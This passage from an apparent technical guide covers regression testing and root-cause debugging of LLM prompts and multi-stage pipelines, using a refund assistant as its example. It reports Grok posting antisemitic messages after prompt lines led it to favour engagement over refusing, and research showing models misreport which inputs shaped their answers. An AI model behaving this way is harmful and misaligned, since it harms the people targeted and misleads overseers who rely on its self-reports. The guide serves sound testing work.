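The stage test also needs labels. If someone takes a minute to decide the right request type for each message, labelling 585 messages takes almost ten hours, though the team can reuse the labels for later edits. This work is worthwhile when the team knows which stage it changed. But if the provider upgrades the model behind all four stages, testing each one this thoroughly takes 2,340 stage labels, more than the 2,050 final outcomes needed for the end-to-end test.

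The formula treats the two versions as if they ran on separate cases. Pairing reduces the number needed, and Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the adjustment. The term in square brackets becomes:

*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*) − 2*ρ*√[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)]

The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly the two versions tend to pass and fail the same cases. With *ρ* = 0.5, the stage test needs about 320 cases and the end-to-end test about 1,030. In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect the observed gap with 80% power.

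Kotawala also warns against multiplying the figure from some common sample-size calculators by (1 − *ρ*) to allow for pairing. The figure is correct for the calculator's own purpose, but multiplying it this way gives only half the number of cases needed.

Another way to save money is to drop cases whose results never change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a large benchmark, with some randomness added, and nearly half the questions gave the same result every time. In two later comparisons, the remaining questions still included more than 85% of the changed results. Dropping stable cases may work for small numerical changes to a model, but it is risky for prompt edits, which can break a case that has always passed. The cases that matter most to the shop should be among those that always pass.

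### False alarms from testing many rules

The team will probably want a separate result for each of the 40 rules. If it tests each one at 5% significance, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

So a harmless edit will usually appear to have damaged something. If the edit affects only the pipeline's decide stage, the team can limit the rule tests to that stage's 14 rules, which reduces the chance of a false alarm to 51%. In either design, the rules may also share test cases. Their results will then tend to rise and fall together, making a false alarm somewhat less likely.

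The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each rule a threshold of 0.125%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but makes real losses harder to detect. To find the same fall from 98% to 95% with 80% power, an unpaired test would need about 1,230 cases per version for each rule instead of 585.

With less testing, a team can treat the first round as a screen and retest only the rules whose results look worse. If the retest uses fresh cases, about one false alarm in 20 will survive it, and the chance that at least one of the 40 rules produces a false alarm in both rounds falls to about 10%. Rerunning the same cases is less effective because it reduces the effect of random variation between runs but not the effect of chance in which cases the team chose.

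Kübler and colleagues suggest using several tests together. One pools all the results and works best when the loss is spread evenly across tasks. Another takes the largest standardised drop on any task and compares it with a simulation of how large the biggest drop would be by chance across that many tasks. This test works best when only one task has got worse.

### Slices

The overall pass rate can hide a serious decline in one type of case. If change-of-mind returns make up 10% of the test cases and their pass rate falls from 95% to 75%, the overall rate drops by only two points. Results for individual cases are too unstable to show reliably that behaviour got worse. Testers can instead group related cases into slices and track the pass rate of each slice.

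In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024, first posted in 2023) argued for using slices. They tested how well five GPT-3.5 models detected toxic comments, using four prompts and two datasets, and treated every move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons. With one update, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% for the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% for a prompt with examples.

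About 11% of predictions went from right to wrong after an update. Of the updates that improved overall accuracy, 88% caused at least one such error, so a team that treated every newly failing case as a bug would reject these updates. In a set of 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. A moderation team would care more about those errors than about overall accuracy.

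The models are now obsolete and the GitHub set is small, so the exact figures don't matter much. But one result bears on the advice to drop stable cases. Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times and found that 63.8% of the regressions occurred on inputs where the model had given the same answer every time.

The GitHub discussions came with labels that made them easy to group. The refund team can do the same by labelling each test with its request type, its rule and whether the item was on sale. The pipeline already records a request type for each message, but the tester should group cases by the reference label, because an edit to the classify stage could otherwise move cases from one slice to another. Slices also need to be large enough to detect a drop in the pass rate. With 30 cases per version, an unpaired test has 80% power only if the pass rate falls from 95% to about 69%.

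### Finding slices automatically

In August 2026, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, presented a tool that finds slices without labels and predicts which ones a change has made worse. They built it for coding agents that fix reported bugs, and tested it on 500 bugs from 12 Python projects. It works in five steps:

1. Run the old version on every case and keep the logs.
2. Calculate ten behavioural signals from each log, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how far the edits concentrate on one file.
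3. Divide the cases into slices of between 5 and 19. An evolutionary search tries many groupings and favours those whose cases behave alike and mostly pass or mostly fail together.
4. Run one to four cases from each slice on the new version.
5. Rank the slices. Classifiers trained on other changes predict whether each slice has got worse, improved or stayed the same, based on the change in its failure rate and the share of its cases that ran. Slices predicted to have got worse come first. Within each category, the order depends on how much the signals have shifted towards or away from those typical of failure.

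With 52 slices, this takes 52 to 208 runs of the new version instead of 500. Muse and colleagues tried it on two model changes and two prompt changes. They measured how early in the ranking a tester would find the slices that had actually got worse, compared with a random order.

| Change | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Slices that got worse | Gain over random, one case per slice | Gain over random, four cases per slice |
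|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 8% | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 14% | 46% |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 34% | 43% |
| New format for issuing commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 27% | 44% |

In the last row, the new prompt raised the share of bugs fixed by almost 25 points, yet a fifth of the slices got worse. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because Muse and colleagues counted a slice as worse if its failure rate rose at all, even from a single failure. The method of forming slices adds to the problem. A slice in which every case passed on the old run can't improve, and any unlucky failure on the next run makes it look worse. A second run of the old version would show how often this happens.

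The reported ranking gains are also somewhat inflated, because Muse and colleagues chose one of 12 configurations for each change based on its results on that same change. With three cases per slice, the worst configuration did worse than a random order on the change from Sonnet to Opus. CASPER also needs new signals for each kind of application, so the refund team would have to define its own signals, such as whether the assistant looked up the order before deciding. With only a few hundred tests, the team would probably find it simpler to label them by hand.

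### The Claude Code regressions of spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 |
| Code that cleared old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 |
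| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 |

The first change reduced how long the model reasoned by default, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. The company accepted that tradeoff, but users preferred the better results. The tests had worked, but the company had misjudged how much loss in quality to accept.

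The second change was in ordinary code. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. Engineers wrote code to clear the old reasoning once, to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the code cleared it again on every later turn. The agent became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

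This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was a prompt edit. The new Opus 4.7 model tended to write at length, so the team told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time (ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reversed the edit.

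Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks in that evaluation or a margin of error. If a model passed 80% of the tasks before the edit and 77% after it, an unpaired comparison would need about 2,940 tasks per version to detect the drop reliably. Looking at more evaluations also makes a false alarm more likely, though the same drop on two models is less likely to be due to chance. The earlier tests may have been too small or may have lacked the kind of task that the limit harmed.

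Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general decline with no clear pattern. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

The case counts against both long prompts and modular pipelines. The length limit was meant to shorten the agent's messages, but it made the code worse, and side effects like this make a shared prompt hard to test. The caching bug was in separate, ordinary code that engineers could read and test. It arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context handling, the API and the model's reasoning feature. Dividing the system into parts didn't help because no test put those parts into the state that triggered the bug.

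Once both faults are known, the caching bug is easier to guard against than another edit like the length limit. A test that leaves a session idle for an hour, sends two more messages and checks the saved reasoning would catch the bug in a single run. Catching a similar edit takes thousands of runs on the right kind of task.

Anthropic responded by promising to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also said it would continue the line-by-line ablations and limit model-specific instructions to the model they were meant for. It would test changes that might reduce the quality of the agent's work for longer and release them gradually.

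Three months later, in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked two members of the team whether they could be completely confident that a prompt edit had improved the product. Cat Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence." The team starts with outside evaluations and adds a larger set of its own. Most of these check whether the agent completes coding tasks. Others are based on complaints, for example that the agent tells users to go to sleep or stops after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Wu said that these behavioural tests don't yet cover everything.

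A code owner must also approve every change to the system prompt. The team now maintains a separate prompt for each model, and has cut the one for its most capable models by 80%. A shorter prompt has fewer instructions that can conflict, but the team has to test several prompts instead of one.

### When to test and how to release

Behaviour can change even when the prompt hasn't. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends running a fixed regression suite after any change to the model version, the prompt templates or how the system ranks retrieved documents, and after major updates to the documents themselves. For the refund assistant, this would include a new version of the returns policy that the retrieve stage fetches. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* also recommends running the suite on a schedule, which could catch changes that a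 provider doesn't announce.

The team should agree in advance how it will respond to test results. Zhou suggests thresholds that block a release, require further review or start an incident response. Without them, a team under pressure to release may explain away a bad result.

Before releasing a new version, the team can run it in shadow mode, where it receives real messages but its replies aren't sent and its refunds aren't issued. Both versions then handle the same messages, so the team can compare them request by request. This works well for a customer's first message. The customer's later messages respond to the live version, so they don't show how the customer would have responded to the new one.

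The next step is to give the new version to a small share of customers. Zhou advises deciding beforehand what would stop the release, such as a certain error rate or any serious incident. Each customer now gets only one version, so the larger, unpaired sample sizes apply. If the shop has 20,000 conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, it needs just over ten days to collect the 2,050 required to detect a fall from 90.2% to 87.4%. Someone also has to judge whether those conversations went well. A gradual release therefore detects severe failures quickly and small losses slowly, but it limits how many customers are affected in the meantime.

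When a failure reaches customers, *Continuous evals in CI* recommends that the team turn it into a permanent test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without such tests find problems only in production, where fixing one failure creates others. The new test should include slight variations on the original message as well as the message itself. If the assistant wrongly refused a damaged sale item on day 50, the team should also test a full-price item and a different day, or the fix may work only for that customer.

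## Finding the cause of a failure in one long prompt

Suppose a customer asks the single-prompt refund assistant when the money for a broken kettle will arrive, and it replies, "You'll have it by Friday," even though the prompt says never to promise a payment date. To find the cause, the team has to change one thing at a time and measure how often the failure happens. If a developer just rewrites a rule that looks suspicious, the assistant might follow the rule on the next run even if the rewrite did nothing.

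### Reproducing the failure

The team should save everything the model received, including the assembled prompt, the customer's message and the order record, and rerun it repeatedly with the same settings. If the assistant promises a date in 25 of 50 runs, the estimated failure rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 63%.

At that rate, ten runs are enough to test a change that might stop the failure completely. If the change did nothing, the chance of ten runs without a failure would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. A change that only halved the rate would usually still leave at least one failure in ten runs, so detecting it requires comparing more runs.

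Rare failures are much harder to study. If a failure happens in 2% of runs, the team needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The team can look for a version of the message that triggers the failure more often, such as one in which the customer insists on a date, but that version may fail for a different reason.

The fault may not be in the instructions at all:

| Possible cause | What to try | Sign that it matters |
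|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | Compare the text the model received with the text the team meant to send | An outdated rule or a missing order record |
| Model version | Send the same text to the previous version | The failure rate changes |
| Customer's message | Reword it or change one detail | The failure depends on one phrase or fact |
| One instruction | Remove it | The failure stops |
| A conflict between instructions | State which one takes priority | The failure stops although both are still there |

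Checking the code first makes sense because comparing two texts takes no model runs.

### Removing one rule at a time

The simplest way to search the prompt is ablation, one rule at a time:

1. Remove one rule and leave the other 39 in place.
2. Run the saved request ten times.
3. Restore the rule and move on to the next.
4. Retest any removal that stopped the failure, alongside the original prompt.

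Removing each of 40 rules in turn and running the shortened prompt ten times takes 400 runs before any retests. If no single removal has any effect, there is still about a 4% chance that at least one of the shortened prompts goes ten runs without a failure. Anthropic removed lines one at a time when it traced part of Claude Code's decline to a length limit.

This method also works when a failure needs two rules together, because removing either one stops it. It doesn't work when either rule is enough on its own. Suppose rule 12 says "Tell customers that refunds take three to five days" and rule 31 says "End every reply with what happens next and when". Each can lead the assistant to promise a date:

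| Prompt | Runs with a promised date |
|---|---|
| All 40 rules | 5 of 10 |
| Without rule 12 | 5 of 10 |
| Without rule 31 | 6 of 10 |
| Without rules 12 and 31 | 0 of 10 |

A developer who stopped after the single removals would conclude that neither rule mattered. Removing both rules together shows their effect, but testing all 780 pairs takes 7,800 runs. With that many tests, there is also about an even chance that removing some harmless pair will be followed by ten runs without a failure, so the team has to retest any pair that seems to be the cause.

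A team can start with the likeliest pairs. If five rules mention timing, there are only ten pairs of them, which take 100 runs.

Another option is a covering array, the kind of table that testers use to combine input conditions. Nine versions of the prompt, each without about half the rules, are enough to leave out every pair of rules at least once. At least one version therefore lacks both rule 12 and rule 31, and the failure should disappear there. The team then restores that version's missing rules one at a time, and either rule 12 or rule 31 alone brings the failure back. The search takes about 290 runs, but a prompt with half its rules missing may behave differently for unrelated reasons.

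### Delta debugging

Programmers face a similar problem when a large file crashes a program and they don't know which part is responsible. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) presents an algorithm, ddmin, that shrinks the file automatically. In a total of 139 test runs, it reduced 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla web browser to three, and 896 lines of a web page to one.

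Applied to a prompt, ddmin works as follows:

1. Divide the rules into two halves and test each half alone.
2. If one half still causes the failure, discard the other and start again with what is left.
3. If neither does, divide the rules into smaller groups. Test each group alone, then test the prompt without each group.
4. If the failure survives without a group, discard that group and continue.
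5. Stop when removing any one of the remaining rules makes the failure disappear.

Hildebrandt and Zeller call the result 1-minimal. A smaller set might still cause the failure, because the algorithm doesn't check every way of removing several rules at once.

If a single rule causes the failure in every prompt that contains it, the search takes at most about 2 log₂ *n* tests for *n* rules. In the worst case it takes *n*² + 3*n* tests. For 40 rules, these limits are about 11 and 1,720 tests, or about 110 and 17,200 runs at ten runs per test.

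In the kettle example, ddmin finds one of the two rules quickly:

| Test | Rules kept | Failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–20 | Yes |
| 2 | 1–10 | No |
| 3 | 11–20 | Yes |
| 4 | 11–15 | Yes |
| 5 | 11–12 | Yes |
| 6 | 11 | No |
| 7 | 12 | Yes |

The first step discarded rule 31, so the search never tested it. If the team deletes rule 12 from the full prompt, the failure will continue, and a second search through the remaining 39 rules will find rule 31. The two searches take about 140 runs, far fewer than testing every pair would take.

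Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, give the same warning about a tool that uses delta debugging to study refusals of harmless requests. In one example, a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a background process, and the tool traces the refusal to that word. Replacing it with "terminate" gets an answer. A request may contain several such triggers, but the tool returns only one, so the researchers call it a sufficient trigger, not the unique root cause. They also point out that a shortened text may fail for a different reason from the original. Given a refund prompt with only two rules left, a model might promise a date because the rule against doing so has been removed. The team testing the prompt can reduce this risk by keeping that rule and the basic task description in every version.

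Random variation can also mislead the search, since a single run that passes by chance may make it keep the wrong half. Hildebrandt and Zeller's method allows a third outcome, "unresolved", for tests without a clear result. The refund team could treat the failure as persisting if it appears in at least three of ten runs, as gone if it appears in none, and the test as unresolved otherwise. If the failure's true rate is 50%, about 5% of tests would be unresolved and need more runs.

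In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used a similar rule to shorten the worked examples in a prompt while keeping the model's output the same. They accepted a shorter version only if the output matched both times on each of two test requests. On average, ddmin removed 65% of the text. But when they ran each final version ten more times at temperature zero, only four of the six models gave the right output every time, so two matching runs were not always enough.

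The text a prompt needed also varied by model. At temperature zero, the text sufficient for Qwen 2.5 32B produced no valid output on any of the other five models. A team should therefore search on the model its customers use.

Delta debugging can also start from an edit. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) extended the method to find the difference between a passing case and a failing one. If replies never promised dates under last week's prompt and only six lines have changed since then, the team can search those six lines instead of all 40 rules. The search shows which change triggered the failure, though that change may only have exposed a conflict with an older rule.

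### Fitting a model to random removals

A third approach removes many parts at random and uses statistics to estimate the effect of each one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed it to find which sentences in a document led a model to make a particular statement. It has four steps:

1. Create many versions of the text, leaving each sentence out with a probability of one half.
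2. Measure the probability *p* that the model would give its original response to each version.
3. Convert each probability to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value and so suits a linear formula better.
4. Fit that formula to the results.

The formula is:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w₁v₁* + *w₂v₂* + … + *wₙvₙ*

Each *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight *wᵢ* estimates how much that sentence contributed.

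In one example, 32 versions were enough for a document of 98 sentences. So few can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and the fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. Across three sets of question-answering and summarisation tasks, 32 versions did at least as well as removing each sentence one at a time.

Random removal also identifies both rules in the kettle example. When rule 12 is present, the failure rate is 50%. When it is missing, rule 31 is still present half the time, so the failure rate averages 25%. Rule 12 therefore gets a clear score, and rule 31 does too for the same reason. But a linear formula can't represent the fact that either rule alone is enough to cause the failure. It would wrongly predict that removing just one of them from the full prompt helps, so the team still has to test removing both.

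*SPEX* (2025) looks for such interactions directly. It avoids testing every combination because a few interactions often explain most of a model's output. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that SPEX can handle about 1,000 parts, while an earlier framework for scoring interactions was limited to about 20.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method needs the model's probability of giving a particular response, which many hosted models don't provide. The refund team could use the failure rate over ten runs instead, but that is noisier, so 32 versions might be too few. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on facts in documents, and an instruction that applies to the whole conversation may be harder to trace.

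| Method, for 40 rules | Versions to test | Runs at ten each | Result in the kettle example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one rule at a time | 40 | 400 | Finds neither rule |
| Remove every pair | 780 | 7,800 | Finds both |
| Delta debugging | About 11 to 1,720 | About 110 to 17,200 | Finds one rule per search |
| Random removals | 32 or more | 320 or more | Gives both rules high scores |

For most failures, it is reasonable to remove single rules first and use another method if that finds nothing.

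### Removing blocks from Claude Code's prompt

Mason's *Imperative Interference* experiment on Claude Code's prompt also shows how much the effect of removing a block can depend on the setting. Of the prompt's 56 blocks, 34 had to stay because removing them would have broken tool calls or security rules, so ablation could not trace a failure to any of them.

Mason translated the prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish and compared four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Medium 3.1. Every removal lowered Haiku's average score in English, but most removals raised it in Spanish. For example, removing the block against time estimates lowered the score by 0.140 in English and raised it by 0.078 in Spanish. Mason also used a covering array to test pairs of blocks. The average effect was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish.

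Mason's explanation is that commands carry a different social force in each language. To test this, Mason rewrote one block, about saving code, as a list of what was enabled, disabled or required. Differences between languages on that block's test fell by 81%, more than on any of the other 21 tests (*p* = 0.045), and Haiku's score in Mandarin rose from 0 to 1. Rewriting the three Spanish commands changed the average effect of removing pairs from +0.010 to −0.055.

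The rewriting may have changed more than the tone. One Spanish command began "you must proactively use", and its replacement began by listing the tool as "available", which sounds optional. Translation also changed some of the content. For example, the name of the Explore tool became an ordinary Spanish verb, and Haiku's score on the test for that tool fell from 1.00 to 0.22.

The statistical evidence is also weak, with only three runs per test, and Mason didn't test whether the difference between English and Spanish could be due to chance. The model under test judged some of its own answers, on seven of the 22 tests according to one passage of the paper and 18 according to another. The paper also gives Gemini's score on the code-saving test in Mandarin as 1.00 in one place and 0.00 in another. Still, the experiments took 19,118 model calls and cost $69 in total, so other teams could afford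 to repeat them with more runs.

### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 had brought a set of outdated instructions back into the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours.

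Willison (2025) quotes the part of xAI's account that describes how it found the responsible lines. The company says it conducted "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three instructions:

- to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply "just like a human", keep it engaging and not repeat what the post already said

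According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to make a reply engaging, and to reinforce opinions that users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. xAI singled out the instruction to follow a post's tone and context, which made Grok prioritize consistency with earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

The explanation is plausible, but xAI's description of the ablations doesn't include the number of runs, the failure rates or the effect of removing each line, so outsiders can't tell whether one line was enough to cause the posts or all three were needed. Willison also found that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. Anyone looking for the cause in those files would have missed that line, so the team should save the text the model actually receives.

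xAI removed the outdated code, but the instructions may not have been the whole problem. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes a post from July 12 in which Musk, the company's owner, described spending several hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes through the system prompt. Musk blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model. If so, the three lines brought out tendencies that came from training, and another model might have followed the same lines without praising Hitler.

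### Asking the model which instruction it followed

The model's own explanation of why it promised a date is weak evidence, though it may sound convincing, and it does not replace these experiments. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compared models' statements about their own behaviour with what happened when the prompt changed. In one case, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours a jigsaw puzzle would take and told it to give a smaller number than it calculated. When asked which part of the prompt most affected its answer, the model chose the instruction to give a smaller number. Removing that instruction changed none of five answers, because the model had been ignoring it, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five.

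In another case, a false note about someone's weight changed the answer to a sum in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models had predicted that the note would make no difference. Zeng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate mistakes. Across the full benchmark, current models did somewhat better than a simple guess based on their usual behaviour, but they did not consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models did. In one comparison, after Qwen and Llama had both been trained on such questions, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did.

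*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang et al., 2026) tested whether 11 leading models would report when a user's suggestion had changed their answer. It measured this by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where the suggestion changed the answer and cases where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.50, and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them mentioned an influential suggestion at most 31% of the time.

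Training improved this for four small open models, which then scored 0.85 to 0.90 when the user suggested an answer. But when the suggested answer was in the system prompt, Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. The training included no examples with system prompts, and a suggested answer is not the same as a rule of behaviour. Even so, the result suggests that asking the model may be an unreliable way to debug a system prompt. The model's answer can still identify a rule that may have caused the failure, and the team can test this by removing the rule.

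### What removal can't show

Removing a rule also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. Either change could affect the result, and one of Mason's experiments suggests that length alone can matter. Mason padded the shorter Mandarin prompt with neutral text until it was as long as the English one. Haiku's score fell from 1.0 to 0.28 on the Explore test, while Gemini's rose from 0.0 to 1.0 on a test about communicating in plain text.

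The refund team can check for this by testing two versions of the prompt, one with rule 12 deleted and one with it replaced by neutral text of the same length. If the failure stops in both, the rule's content is the likely cause. The team can also move the rule unchanged to see whether its position matters.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the source of an answer without changing the prompt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tries this with an artificial 12-paragraph system prompt and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. The method estimates how much of the model's internal activity behind an answer came from each paragraph, then compares this with the estimate for a neutral question. Teams that rent a model through a provider usually can't use this method.

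Ablation also can't show that a rule is useless. If removing "never promise a payment date" changes nothing, the model may already avoid such promises because of its training. The next version of the model may start making them. Yang and colleagues found this kind of change when they compared how updates affected stated and unstated requirements. The rule may also matter for requests that the team didn't test.

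For the same reason, finding a rule that causes a failure doesn't mean the team should delete it. Because of rule 31, the assistant promises dates, but it also tells customers what happens next. The team could limit the rule to steps whose timing the shop controls, then rerun the full test suite.

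## Finding the cause of a failure in a multi-stage pipeline

Suppose a customer asks for a refund because a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The order is 50 days old, which is too late for a change of mind but not for a damaged item, yet the refund pipeline rejects the request. The team can check what each stage passed on and find the faulty stage before experimenting with any prompt. With a single prompt, the team would have to look for the cause among all 40 rules.

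### What to record at each interface

The refund team needs a record of what each stage received as well as what it produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable format, used in its TraceElephant benchmark. For each step, the record includes the name of the component that acted, its complete input, its output, and the arguments and results of any tool calls. For the whole run, it includes the task, every component's prompt and tools, and the system's code. The team should also save the date, the model version and settings, and copies of the order record and policy text as they were during the run, because the live versions may change before anyone investigates.

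For the cracked kettle, the record might look like this:

| Stage | Recorded output | Output the customer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | "Changed mind" | "Damaged" |
| Retrieve | Order record, change-of-mind policy | Order record, damaged-goods policy |
| Decide | Refuse, because the order is over 45 days old | Approve $40 |
| Limit check | Refuse | Approve $40 |
| Write the reply | A polite refusal | A confirmation |

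Every output is wrong for this customer, but only one of the five stages, classify, produced the wrong output for its input. Given the label "changed mind", the retrieve stage correctly fetched the change-of-mind policy, and the decide stage correctly refused under it.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the inputs help an LLM-based investigator. It named the exact faulty step in 30% of failures when it could browse the full record. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without both the inputs and the description of the task and system. They also found that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of the failures in an earlier benchmark, Who&When, because its logs contain only outputs.

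### Replacing one result and rerunning the rest

The record suggests that the wrong label caused the refusal. To test this, the team corrects the label and runs the later stages again:

1. Rerun the later stages on the saved records without changing anything, and check that the failure comes back.
2. Find the first output that is wrong for the input its stage received.
3. Replace it with the right output and rerun all the later stages several times.
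4. If the failure continues, keep the correction and look for the next wrong output.
5. Once the failure stops, try each correction on its own to see which ones were necessary.

If the pipeline refuses the refund in all ten runs with the label "changed mind" and in none of the ten runs with "damaged", the label is causing the refusal.

This takes few model calls because the earlier stages don't have to run again. Correcting the output of each of the four model calls in turn takes six later calls in total, or 60 at ten runs each. This identifies the faulty stage but not the faulty rule. If the classify stage is at fault, removing each of its eight rules in turn takes another 80 calls, for a total of 140, compared with 400 for the single prompt. Finding a fault among the decide stage's 14 rules would take 200 calls in total. In either case, someone has to know the right output at each interface.

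The first step guards against a replay that differs from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. A tester who only compared the copies with each other would have missed this. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed, and saving it too removed the differences. No language model took part and the final scores never changed, so it is unknown how often this problem would mislead a real investigation.

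Replaying a stage is simpler in a fixed pipeline, where its behaviour usually depends only on its saved input. The behaviour of an agent that browses websites or edits files also depends on the state of those sites and files. *DoVer* (2025) presents a tool that tests an explanation of a failure by changing a message or plan and rerunning the agents from that point. The tool needs checkpoints, and adding them to existing systems took considerable engineering work.

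### When two stages both make a mistake

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turn this kind of replacement into a definition. For a mistake that agent *i* makes at step *t* of a failed run:

*Δ*(*i*, *t*) = 1 if correcting the mistake makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise

A mistake with a value of 1 is a decisive error. When it is corrected, the earlier steps stay the same and the later steps respond to the correction. If a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest as the cause. Because an LLM's output varies, a team would in practice look for a correction that clearly lowers the failure rate.

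Two stages can each make a decisive error in the same run. Suppose the order record for the kettle includes a courier's note that the box was crushed, and the decide stage has a rule to escalate when the record contradicts the request type. The classify stage still labels the request "changed mind", and the decide stage misses the note and doesn't escalate.

| Label | Decide stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
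| "Changed mind" | Overlooks the note | Wrong refusal |
| "Damaged" | Overlooks the note | Refund |
| "Changed mind" | Notices the note and escalates | A person approves the refund |

Correcting either mistake would prevent the failure, so both are decisive. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the classify stage is to blame because it acted first. Chen and colleagues would blame the decide stage. In their benchmark, the decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and a mistake is still recoverable while a later component is responsible for catching it. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, they blame the verifier.

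The choice depends on what the team wants to know. The shop would probably fix the classify stage first, since a correct label leads to a refund without taking up anyone's time. But improving the check in the decide stage would also protect customers from other wrong labels. Blame also depends on the specification, because the decide stage made no mistake if no rule required it to look for contradictions. In that case, the team might want to add the rule.

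Two mistakes can also each be enough to cause the failure, like the two rules behind the promised payment date in the single prompt. If the decide stage also wrongly applies the 45-day limit to damaged goods, correcting the label doesn't remove the refusal. The procedure therefore keeps each correction and moves on.

The definition is less informative about late stages. Replacing the decision with "approve" produces a refund whatever caused the refusal. To find out whether the decide stage was at fault, the tester still has to check whether its output was right for its input.

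### Finding the culprit by reading the log

Replay takes effort, so researchers have tried giving a language model the log and asking it what went wrong. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from free-form multi-agent systems, in which the agents decide during the run who acts next and one agent may act dozens of times. In the refund pipeline, each stage has a narrow job and acts once, in a known order. The accuracy figures for free-form systems are therefore a poor guide to how hard that pipeline would be to debug.

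Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems that tried to answer questions requiring research and tools. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems. The exception, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

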